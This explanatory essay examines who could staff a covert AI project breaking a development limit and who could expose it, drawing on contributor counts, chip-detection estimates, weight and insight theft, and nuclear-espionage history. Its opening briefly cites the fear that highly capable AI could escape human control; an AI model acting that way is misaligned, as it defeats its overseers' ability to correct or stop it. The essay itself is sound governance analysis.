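# Insiders and defectors in secret AI projects: who could staff them and who would expose them

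## What is a secret AI project, and why do its people matter?

A secret AI project, or covert project, is AI development that breaks an agreed or legal limit and that its managers hide from the people who check compliance. No international agreement on such a limit is in force. Researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than humans could escape human control. Under any of these drafts, a government or company might sign and then continue the work in secret. It would need skilled staff to do so, and each of them would know something valuable to an inspector.

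### What frontier AI is made from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Developers train such a system by running a program that works through huge quantities of text, code and other data, adjusting a very long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions, until the system performs well. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness on security at AI companies, describes a finished model as simply a large file on a computer, which is why its theft is such a worry.

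Training needs large numbers of specialised chips. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI tracks the buildings that house these chips. Its *AI data centers* describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities and can go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Methods also matter, because algorithmic insights, the know-how that lets a developer get more capability out of the same computing power, can replace chips to a surprising degree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a job that needs 10,000 chips would need fewer than 400 three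 years later. Some single ideas bring large gains, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

Somebody has to know how to put all this together. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't get from documents alone. For instance, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and a team that has watched a few of them fail has an advantage over one that has only read the papers.

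### What a limit would forbid

A development limit is a pause, cap or ban on some AI training or research, set by law or international agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a strict example. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would be banned above 10²³.

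The draft would also require any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Cluster size matters because it determines how quickly a project could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, while 10,000 of them would reach it in little more than a day.

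Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for missing chips. Their list includes work on making general-purpose training much more efficient, spreading training over many small sites, and designing better AI chips. Research on medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue.

Other drafts set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four have numerical caps, and the loosest would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the strictest. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario written as a policy recommendation, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. A limit could also apply to only one country and be based on what a system can do instead of how much computing went into it, an option that AI Futures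 Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers. Whether a training run counts as a covert project could therefore depend on which rule applies.

### Who might break it

Verification is the set of methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping a rule. How hard it is depends a good deal on who is cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator.

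The most alarming kind of secret AI project is a state programme to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project. It would have excellent security and perhaps data centres that no outsider knows about, so inspectors may not know there is anything to inspect.

A known company that cheats poses a different problem from a secret project. Scher's examples of known companies, which are highly competent, generally law-abiding and easy to find, include OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such a company might hide a forbidden experiment inside permitted work. Inspectors would at least know whom to ask, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they question employees on site, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear plants.

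That leaves scattered researchers, such as academics and small groups who carry on out of conviction. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach that needs little computing power. They have hardly any organisation to inform on. But people who break a rule on principle sometimes want others to know, and Scher points out that these researchers might publish their results.

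### Insiders, and what they can do with a secret

An insider is a person with authorised access to a project's people, places, code or secrets. Insiders include scientists, but also the electrician who wired the building and the accountant who paid for the chips.

A leak is any unauthorised disclosure by an insider to an outsider, whether deliberate or careless. An engineer at a hidden data centre becomes a leaker if she complains to her brother about the night shifts and lets slip what the machines are for. If she decides that the project is wrong and reports it to an inspectorate or a newspaper, she is a whistleblower. If she leaves for another side and takes her knowledge to a rival, or her evidence to an inspector, she is a defector. If she has been passing files to a foreign intelligence service while working there, she is a spy. A spy usually stays in her job and hopes that nobody ever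 learns of the loss, whereas a defector's employer can at least see that she has left.

These labels overlap. A defector who brings documents to inspectors is also a whistleblower, and the draft treaty would protect a report that her managers would call a betrayal. An engineer might also defect in the other direction, leaving a law-abiding company and taking its algorithmic insights into a covert project. The people who could expose such a project therefore come from much the same small pool as the people who could build it.

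*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies tend to make the competitors in a technological race more hostile to each other and to shrink the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less room for caution.

### Exposed to whom?

A secret can leak to a rival government without becoming public. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave details of the atomic bomb to Soviet intelligence before the American public knew about the bomb.

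Different audiences could respond differently to learning of a covert AI project. A rival government may say nothing, perhaps to protect its source or because it would rather copy the work than stop it. An inspectorate has a duty to act but may lack the power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a short-notice "challenge inspection" needs the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection of itself, even if the report that prompted it were true.

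The public can protest loudly but cannot demand access to a project's facilities. Still, a newspaper story informs the other two audiences at the same time, which a private tip to a foreign embassy does not. Some proposals would rely on the public more directly through societal verification, in which citizens and employees report violations by their own government or employer.

### When the chips are out of sight

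If inspectors could find every chip, they would depend much less on insiders choosing to come forward. They nearly can for the largest sites, because chips give off heat and need cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists cooling equipment as a key feature that makes big data centres discoverable from satellite images.

Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection starts to fail at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or ten megawatts of power. At a tenth of that size, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at a hundredth, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier caught every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the estimate also assumes that nobody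 is trying to hide. If a project does try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

Chip sales records give a looser bound. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on how many chips a cheat could have, but it isn't evidence that anyone has that many.

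Plan A is more hopeful, but even it leaves some chips missing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China, with a year's head start on the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

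Research can get by on very few chips. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone own without registration. Proving that a method works at full scale takes many more chips, which raises the risk of discovery.

A building is also poor evidence of what goes on inside it. Epoch AI concedes, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, or how much. Someone who works there can provide that information. After sorting through 28 possible verification methods, Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. This opinion is informed but untested,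 but the logic seems right, at least while people, rather than AI systems, do most of the research.

### The trouble with hiring

A secret AI project with more staff can try more ideas at once, keep more machines running and catch more mistakes. However, each new hire is also one more person who might talk. The leak rate, meaning the chance that one insider reveals the secret in one year, may be tiny for any given engineer, but the risk accumulates across the whole staff and over the years the project runs.

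There are ways to reduce this problem, but each has a drawback. The manager can keep the team small and accept slower work, or compartmentalise the project so that each worker gets only the information their own task requires. An engineer who has seen only one part of the project can reveal only that part, but she also can't tell a colleague that the experiment he is running already failed last month. Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but that a handful of people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Projects of this second kind are probably the easiest to hide but also the least likely to succeed.

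Critics of a ban worry that the work would continue in secret. Companies working openly would stop, they argue, and the least scrupulous people would carry on without outside scrutiny. Suspicion would make this worse, since a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

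Secret projects are usually said to be hard to staff, because most researchers want a legal job, a salary and a career they can talk about. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Applied to the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, it would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. That is not many if they are scattered across the world, but they could be a serious team if one government gathered them in one place. The threat of prison also does little to deter people who work for the government that would have to prosecute them.

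Supporters of Plan A answer that such a team would still lose. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox argue that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that, in its scenario, such a project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. A reader of the group's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself for China, so signing the deal and cheating on it would benefit China even if the covert project never caught up.

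## How many skilled people does a frontier AI project need?

When a company releases an AI model, it often publishes a technical report that lists the people who worked on it. These lists are the best public evidence of how many people a frontier project needs, although companies don't compile them for that purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the names for three models in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 contributors, 85 of them "core"; Meta's Llama 3 had 529, 222 of them core; and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, 712 of them core.

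Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and far better ones have since replaced them. The counts are also hard to compare, because each company decides whom to credit and what "core" means. Even two counts of the same list can differ. Scher and colleagues counted 559 authors on the Llama 3 paper, 30 more than Baker and colleagues did, perhaps because Baker's team left out external collaborators.

### Newer teams, large and small

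Scher and colleagues also counted the contributors listed for several later models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 470. The Chinese models have fewer, with 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

DeepSeek now credits about three times as many people as it did in 2024, and more than OpenAI credited for GPT-5, though people usually cite it as a tiny team that caught up with much larger companies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names about 270 people in research and engineering and another 48 in business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out a few months later, names about 465 and 126 in the same groups. DeepSeek grew while its engineers were already relying on AI for programming. In an internal survey of 85 developers and researchers, 52% said V4 was ready to be their main coding model, and most of the rest leaned towards yes.

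Some teams are still very small, including several in South Korea. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 people: 18 who built the model, 20 who prepared the data, two who looked after the computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 for the previous version. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 52 for a model from the company Upstage. Outside South Korea, *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) names 38 for a model whose makers documented it unusually openly.

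None of these four models was among the world's best when it was released, so they are better evidence of what it takes to follow the frontier than to lead it.

| Model | Year | Core contributors | All listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 85 | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini | 2023 | 712 | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 222 | 529 | Baker and colleagues |
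| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | – | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | – | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | – | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | – | 168 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | – | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 23 | 38 | Tang and colleagues |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | 25 | 60 | Cheon and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | – | about 320 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
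| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 39 | 52 | Park and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | – | 43 | Baek and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | – | about 590 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

### Who is missing, and who could be spared

Baker and colleagues warn that such lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as the workers who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' employees and the developer's own product staff. The GPT-4 count is especially incomplete because Microsoft helped design and manage the infrastructure on which OpenAI trained the model, but OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division as a whole, apparently without listing its engineers.

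Other people see part of a project without joining it. DeepSeek collects records of how its employees and outside partners use its models at work, and turns the failures into new training tasks. It also asks subject experts to help judge the quality of its training data. These people may know little about how the model works, but some would probably notice if it were much better than any legal model.

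Staff also leave. *DeepSeek-V4* marks ten of its researchers and engineers as departed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* marks nine, seven of whom the earlier paper listed as current staff. More people therefore know about a project than work on it at any one time, and the gap widens every year.

On the other hand, a secret project could do without some of the people on these lists. Business and compliance staff make up about a fifth of DeepSeek's latest list. DeepSeek also compared 3,170 samples of V4's business and everyday writing in Chinese with a Google model's, which a project with no customers would have little reason to do. Gemini's very long list probably partly reflects Google's size and a generous policy on crediting contributors.

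### Three jobs of different sizes

How many people a covert project needs depends mostly on its goal. The smallest job is running stolen weights, which clearly takes far fewer people than training a model, though there seems to be no published headcount for it. Scher notes that running a model needs relatively few chips. For example, the main part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. A dozen good engineers could probably keep such a system running for a small group of users. Improving the stolen model would take more people, unless it could do much of the research itself.

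Building a new model by copying known methods is a larger job. The Korean teams did roughly this, with between 40 and 60 people. Much of the work is preparing data and practice tasks. Baek and colleagues list more people under data than under the model. DeepSeek reports that it used no new algorithms in the later stages of training V4.1-Flash, and that essentially all of the gains in those stages came from better practice tasks and environments. Software now produces much of this material, but people had to build the software and still have to check its output.

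These small teams also had help that a covert project would lack. Of the 13 additional contributors to Solar Open 2, 11 worked at universities, including Stanford and New York University. A small team depends on people who each know a great deal. In the K2-V2 report, one person appears under four of the seven headings that divide up the core team's work. A manager would have trouble compartmentalising a project of that size, because nearly everyone would need to know about much of the work.

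The largest job is to advance the frontier, which means finding methods that nobody has published. Many past discoveries of this kind took little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computation the experiments used and how fast the hardware was. Scher's figure that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents comes from this analysis. The eight researchers who developed the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

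A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still required a lot of hardware for a short time. To test ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips, its inventors used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a few clever people with eight chips can advance the frontier. Barnett could count only published experiments, so the count omits failed attempts, most of the later work that checked whether an idea held up in larger models, and the innovations of closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The capacity of the hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if the trend continues, the median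 will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

A frontier model combines dozens of innovations, and no single team invents them all. Barnett catalogued 17 for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed only five. Even five may overstate its share, because Barnett suspects that developers are more likely to cite their own work. The rest came from researchers elsewhere, whom DeepSeek didn't have to pay. If a worldwide ban on research worked reasonably well, this free supply would end. A covert project could still use everything already published, but after that it would have to hire people to do the work that outsiders used to do for free, or accept slower progress.

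### From a good idea to a large model

Because small experiments can mislead, developers test promising ideas in larger ones. Scher cites research that found the benefit of several of the most important innovations differs between small and large training runs. An idea that looks useless on eight chips might therefore be valuable on 8,000, or the other way round. DeepSeek describes using a "scaling ladder", a series of trials at increasing sizes, to guide its largest runs.

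Larger training runs need more people as well as more chips. A researcher working alone can run an experiment on eight chips. With thousands of chips, some will break down during the run, data has to reach all of them on time, and the program has to divide the work so that few sit idle. Different specialists usually handle these problems. Large runs can also become unstable, so that the model suddenly stops improving or gets worse. DeepSeek found two techniques that steadied the training of V4 but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. To reduce risk, it also kept many components it had already tested, even though this made the design more complicated. Choosing which techniques to use and which components to keep depends on tacit knowledge.

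DeepSeek's own researchers argue in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that designing software and hardware together lets smaller teams compete. They report that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training total at 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about eight weeks on those chips. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours and performed about as well or worse.

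Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out the experiments that came before the main run. If the figures are roughly right, DeepSeek used about an eleventh of Meta's chip time and, judging by the author lists, a little over a third of its people. Good engineering seems to have reduced the need for chips much more than the need for staff. Even with these savings, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model built on top of V3, used about four times the computation that their draft treaty would allow.

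### How many such people exist

Scher estimates that the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI is between thousands and tens of millions, depending on who is included. The low end includes only technical staff at frontier companies, while the high end includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

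Scher and colleagues explain the sources of these numbers in their earlier work. Six contributor lists, including those for GPT-5 and Kimi K2, total 2,708 names. They raise this to their figure of 5,000 for the top companies to account for those, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little to count. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers, and there are about 47 million professional software developers worldwide.

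Other estimates are much lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of people with the skills to contribute at "hundreds to thousands", even though it includes experts in designing and making chips. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, gave the lowest figure in a 2025 interview. He thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

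I think most of this disagreement is about definitions. Luan counted people who could lead such a project, whereas the figure of 5,000 includes everyone who could do a useful job in one. A covert project would need at least a few people from Luan's group and could fill most of its other posts from the tens of thousands. The estimate of 5,000 is probably too low by now, because DeepSeek's list alone has added almost 400 names since Scher and colleagues counted it.

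### Low, middle and high estimates

The table below gives three rough headcounts for a covert project. "Knowing" staff understand that the work breaks a development limit. "Unwitting" staff help without understanding this, for example by wiring a building, delivering cooling equipment or preparing data. The table leaves out groups that only run stolen weights, since they would not be developing anything.

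| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Copy published methods, some way behind the frontier | Stay close to the frontier | Push beyond the frontier |
| Closest examples | A.X K2, K2-V2 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | Between GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 |
| Technical staff | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Managers, officials and security staff | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| **Total knowing staff** | **50** | **250** | **1,000** |
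| **Unwitting staff** | **100** | **1,000** | **5,000** |

The technical figures are rounded counts from the contributor lists. The next row assumes that a fifth of the staff who know about the project are not technical, which is about the share of business and compliance staff on DeepSeek's latest list. A covert project would have little use for salespeople, but it would need officials to approve its funding, and guards.

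All three cases assume that the whole technical staff know the project is illegal. This is realistic for the low case, where everyone works on everything, but less so for the high case, where a manager could tell many of the engineers that they were working on something legal. If half the technical staff in the middle case believed such a story, the project would have 150 knowing staff and 1,100 unwitting ones. The estimates also assume that people still do most of the research, so better AI could reduce the number of staff needed in every case.

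The figures for unwitting staff are guesses, because Baker and colleagues say which kinds of worker the lists omit but not how many there are. The true numbers could easily be several times higher or lower. The low case assumes the project takes over part of an existing data centre, while the other two assume it builds or enlarges one. Hiding the building would probably raise the number, since Baker and colleagues expect a data centre designed to avoid detection by satellites to cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one.

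## What can an insider carry to a secret project?

A covert project can save work by hiring people who have done it elsewhere, or by obtaining files from people still doing it. How much it saves depends on what they bring. The project can use model weights immediately, but it can't learn from them how to build the next model. Algorithmic insights can improve every later model, provided the project has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A project can rarely acquire tacit knowledge without recruiting the person who has it.

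### Weights

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI companies does not require direct access to the full model's weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers, and only a small share of the staff who know how to build a similar model could take them.

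Nevo and others at RAND have since studied how weights differ from insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever holds the weights can run the model and adapt it without doing any more research. The weights may also reveal some of the methods used to build the model, but they don't include the training data, the training program or any record of failed experiments.

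A stolen model would normally lose its edge quickly because newer models improve so fast. The computing power behind frontier models grows about fivefold each year, according to estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Better methods bring a further threefold gain each year, which makes the combined yearly gain about fifteenfold.

A development limit that worked would change this, because legal developers could no longer overtake the stolen model. It could stay among the best in the world for as long as the limit lasted. That would make existing weights more attractive to steal and more important to guard, especially those of strong models that companies had trained but not released.

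### Algorithmic insights

Some algorithmic insights, such as the transformer, concern the training of a model. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve a model after its main training. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it.

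Researchers need these insights to do their jobs, so a company can't lock them up as it can lock up weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. Guarding one copy doesn't protect the others. A company can keep an insight in fewer places and let fewer people know all of it, but the report describes complete isolation as extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

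Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. But participants in a RAND workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The workshop and its follow-up drew on 20 experts, who rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also saw a major risk of employees accidentally giving something away in casual conversation. These ratings are expert opinion and don't measure how often such losses happen. Companies may never learn of many of these losses, since copying an insight doesn't remove it.

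Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are more valuable strategically than any single model, because a project can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. If a rival had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, for example, the rival would have had no new model to run, but it could have made all its later language models much more useful.

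A recipient without enough chips, data or engineers might get little from the same knowledge, though it could sell that knowledge to someone better equipped. Techniques for improving a finished model are the exception, because applying them takes few resources. A small group could use them on a model that anyone can download.

At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a covert project short of chips could do the same training with a ninth as many if it learned two years' worth of unpublished improvements. No single defector is likely to bring that much. Barnett's count of 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a modern training recipe has many parts, and an engineer may have worked on only one or two. She could also tell her new colleagues which ideas her old company had tried and dropped, which might save them more computing time than any idea that worked.

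An insight can stay valuable for weeks or years. It loses its value when a better method replaces it or when others discover it independently. A ban on research would slow both, so secrets that companies held when the ban began would stay valuable longer than secrets do now.

### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on skill that, like riding a bicycle, is hard to teach through written instructions. If designers stopped work and died without training successors, the physics would survive in textbooks, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft. Their evidence came from interviews with American weapons designers and from the history of the countries that built the bomb.

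The founders of Los Alamos first planned for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because practical matters that had seemed simple turned into research problems.

The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed diagram and description of it, but nobody from the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet team. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The Soviets took four years to get from Fuchs's papers to a test, slightly longer than the original project had taken.

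More than 20 members of Britain's mission to Los Alamos had seen parts of the work, and some of them, including Fuchs, helped compile a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but didn't know how to make all of them. Britain's first plan for a post-war atomic research centre, which was to work on both reactors and weapons, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the atomic programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

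MacKenzie gives approximate dates for five programmes:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Plans of an earlier bomb | Designers of an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, partly from memory | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Fragments | No |

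These dates show that plans were not enough for a quick copy, but they don't show that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the delay. Britain had both plans and experienced people, yet it took as long as France, which apparently had neither. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain had fewer resources for this than the United States. France started later, when more information was public and other countries had shown that a bomb could be built.

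The Livermore laboratory in California, which the United States set up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, is a better test. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, and they didn't have to create a nuclear industry. Their first two test bombs failed, one so badly that it left its tower standing, and the third produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie concedes is evidence against the strongest version of the argument.

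Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, concludes more modestly that missing skills make a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably don't stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

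### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb range from very little to about three years. Khariton's account is near the low end. He said Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because Soviet scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had an obvious reason to defend his team's reputation, but the team would also have had good reason to check papers that came from spies.

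A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and three other spies had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years.

Khariton's team was already working on its own design when Fuchs's papers arrived, but chose to copy the American one because it seemed safer. The team successfully tested its own design in 1951, two years after the copy. That gap fits the middle of the range, but it is only a rough check, because work on the copy took staff away from the team's own design and also taught them a good deal that they could apply to it.

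Ted Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had independently passed on the same design, so the Soviet leaders could be fairly sure that it wasn't an American trick. The stolen papers, along with the published American account of the project, also let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once.

The information also weakened a control on materials. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build. But it was adequate for producing plutonium, and the spies had supplied the design of a plutonium bomb. Algorithmic insights could weaken a limit on chips in much the same way.

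### Does the argument hold for AI?

The materials and equipment for biological weapons are easier to get than plutonium, but knowing how to make the weapons may still not be enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Much depends on how well an organisation gets its specialists to work together, since each knows only part of the job. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about six years and $10 million trying to make such weapons and failed.

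AI developers have an easier time because a program runs as written on any suitable machine, whereas a microbe or a metal casting may behave differently in a new laboratory. They can also correct many of their mistakes within hours or days, while Livermore waited a year between its second and third tests. Much of the field is public, which is how the Korean teams could build respectable models with so few people.

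Skills also become easier to acquire as a field matures. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Many AI techniques have also become easier to use. A free software package may now do what once took a specialist several weeks, and an AI model can often explain how to use the package.

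Some of the skill remains in people, however. Code written at one company may rely on that company's chips, data and internal tools, and its new owners may not know why the programmers made particular choices. Few people have had the chance to practise fixing the problems that very large training runs cause, such as the instability DeepSeek met with V4. An engineer who has seen many such runs might notice trouble early, but she probably couldn't write down everything she looks for.

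Judgement about research is harder still to pass on. Weapons designers simulated nuclear explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement. Dennis says that only 50 Americans had this judgement, even at the height of the Cold War, and that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one of them. AI is a younger field and its researchers take less time to train, but David Luan's figure for frontier AI is still fewer than 150 people.

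A covert project therefore needs little tacit knowledge to run stolen weights. It needs more to copy published methods, but it can learn most of this by trial and error if it has enough chips to spare for failed attempts. A project that wants to push beyond the frontier has nobody to copy, so a few experienced defectors might be more useful to it than any file.

One person sometimes knows enough to reproduce a technology elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early kind of particle accelerator, in Washington in the 1930s, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Berkeley had trained its students to build the whole machine, but an engineer from a large AI company has usually worked on only a small part of the system. A secret AI project might therefore have to recruit several people from different teams to get the same range of knowledge.

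Unlike files, skills fade without use, which gives a long limit on AI development an advantage over a short one. Researchers who moved to other work would slowly lose touch with frontier training, and no younger ones would legally learn it. A covert project that began ten years into a ban would therefore find fewer useful recruits than one that began in the first month. But a project that was already running would keep its own staff in practice.

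### Recent cases

Recent cases of alleged theft from AI companies show what insiders take, or are accused of taking. None of them involved a covert project, since there is no limit on AI development to break.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found that the former Google engineer Linwei Ding had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. It convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding had founded a company in China in 2023 that proposed to train large AI models.

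The judge set aside Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, Business Today (2026) reported. The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

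The secrets concerned Google's AI supercomputers, and prosecutors said Ding's company planned to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. A good description of such a system could spare a project a lot of trial and error, but it would still have to obtain the chips and find people who could keep them running.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

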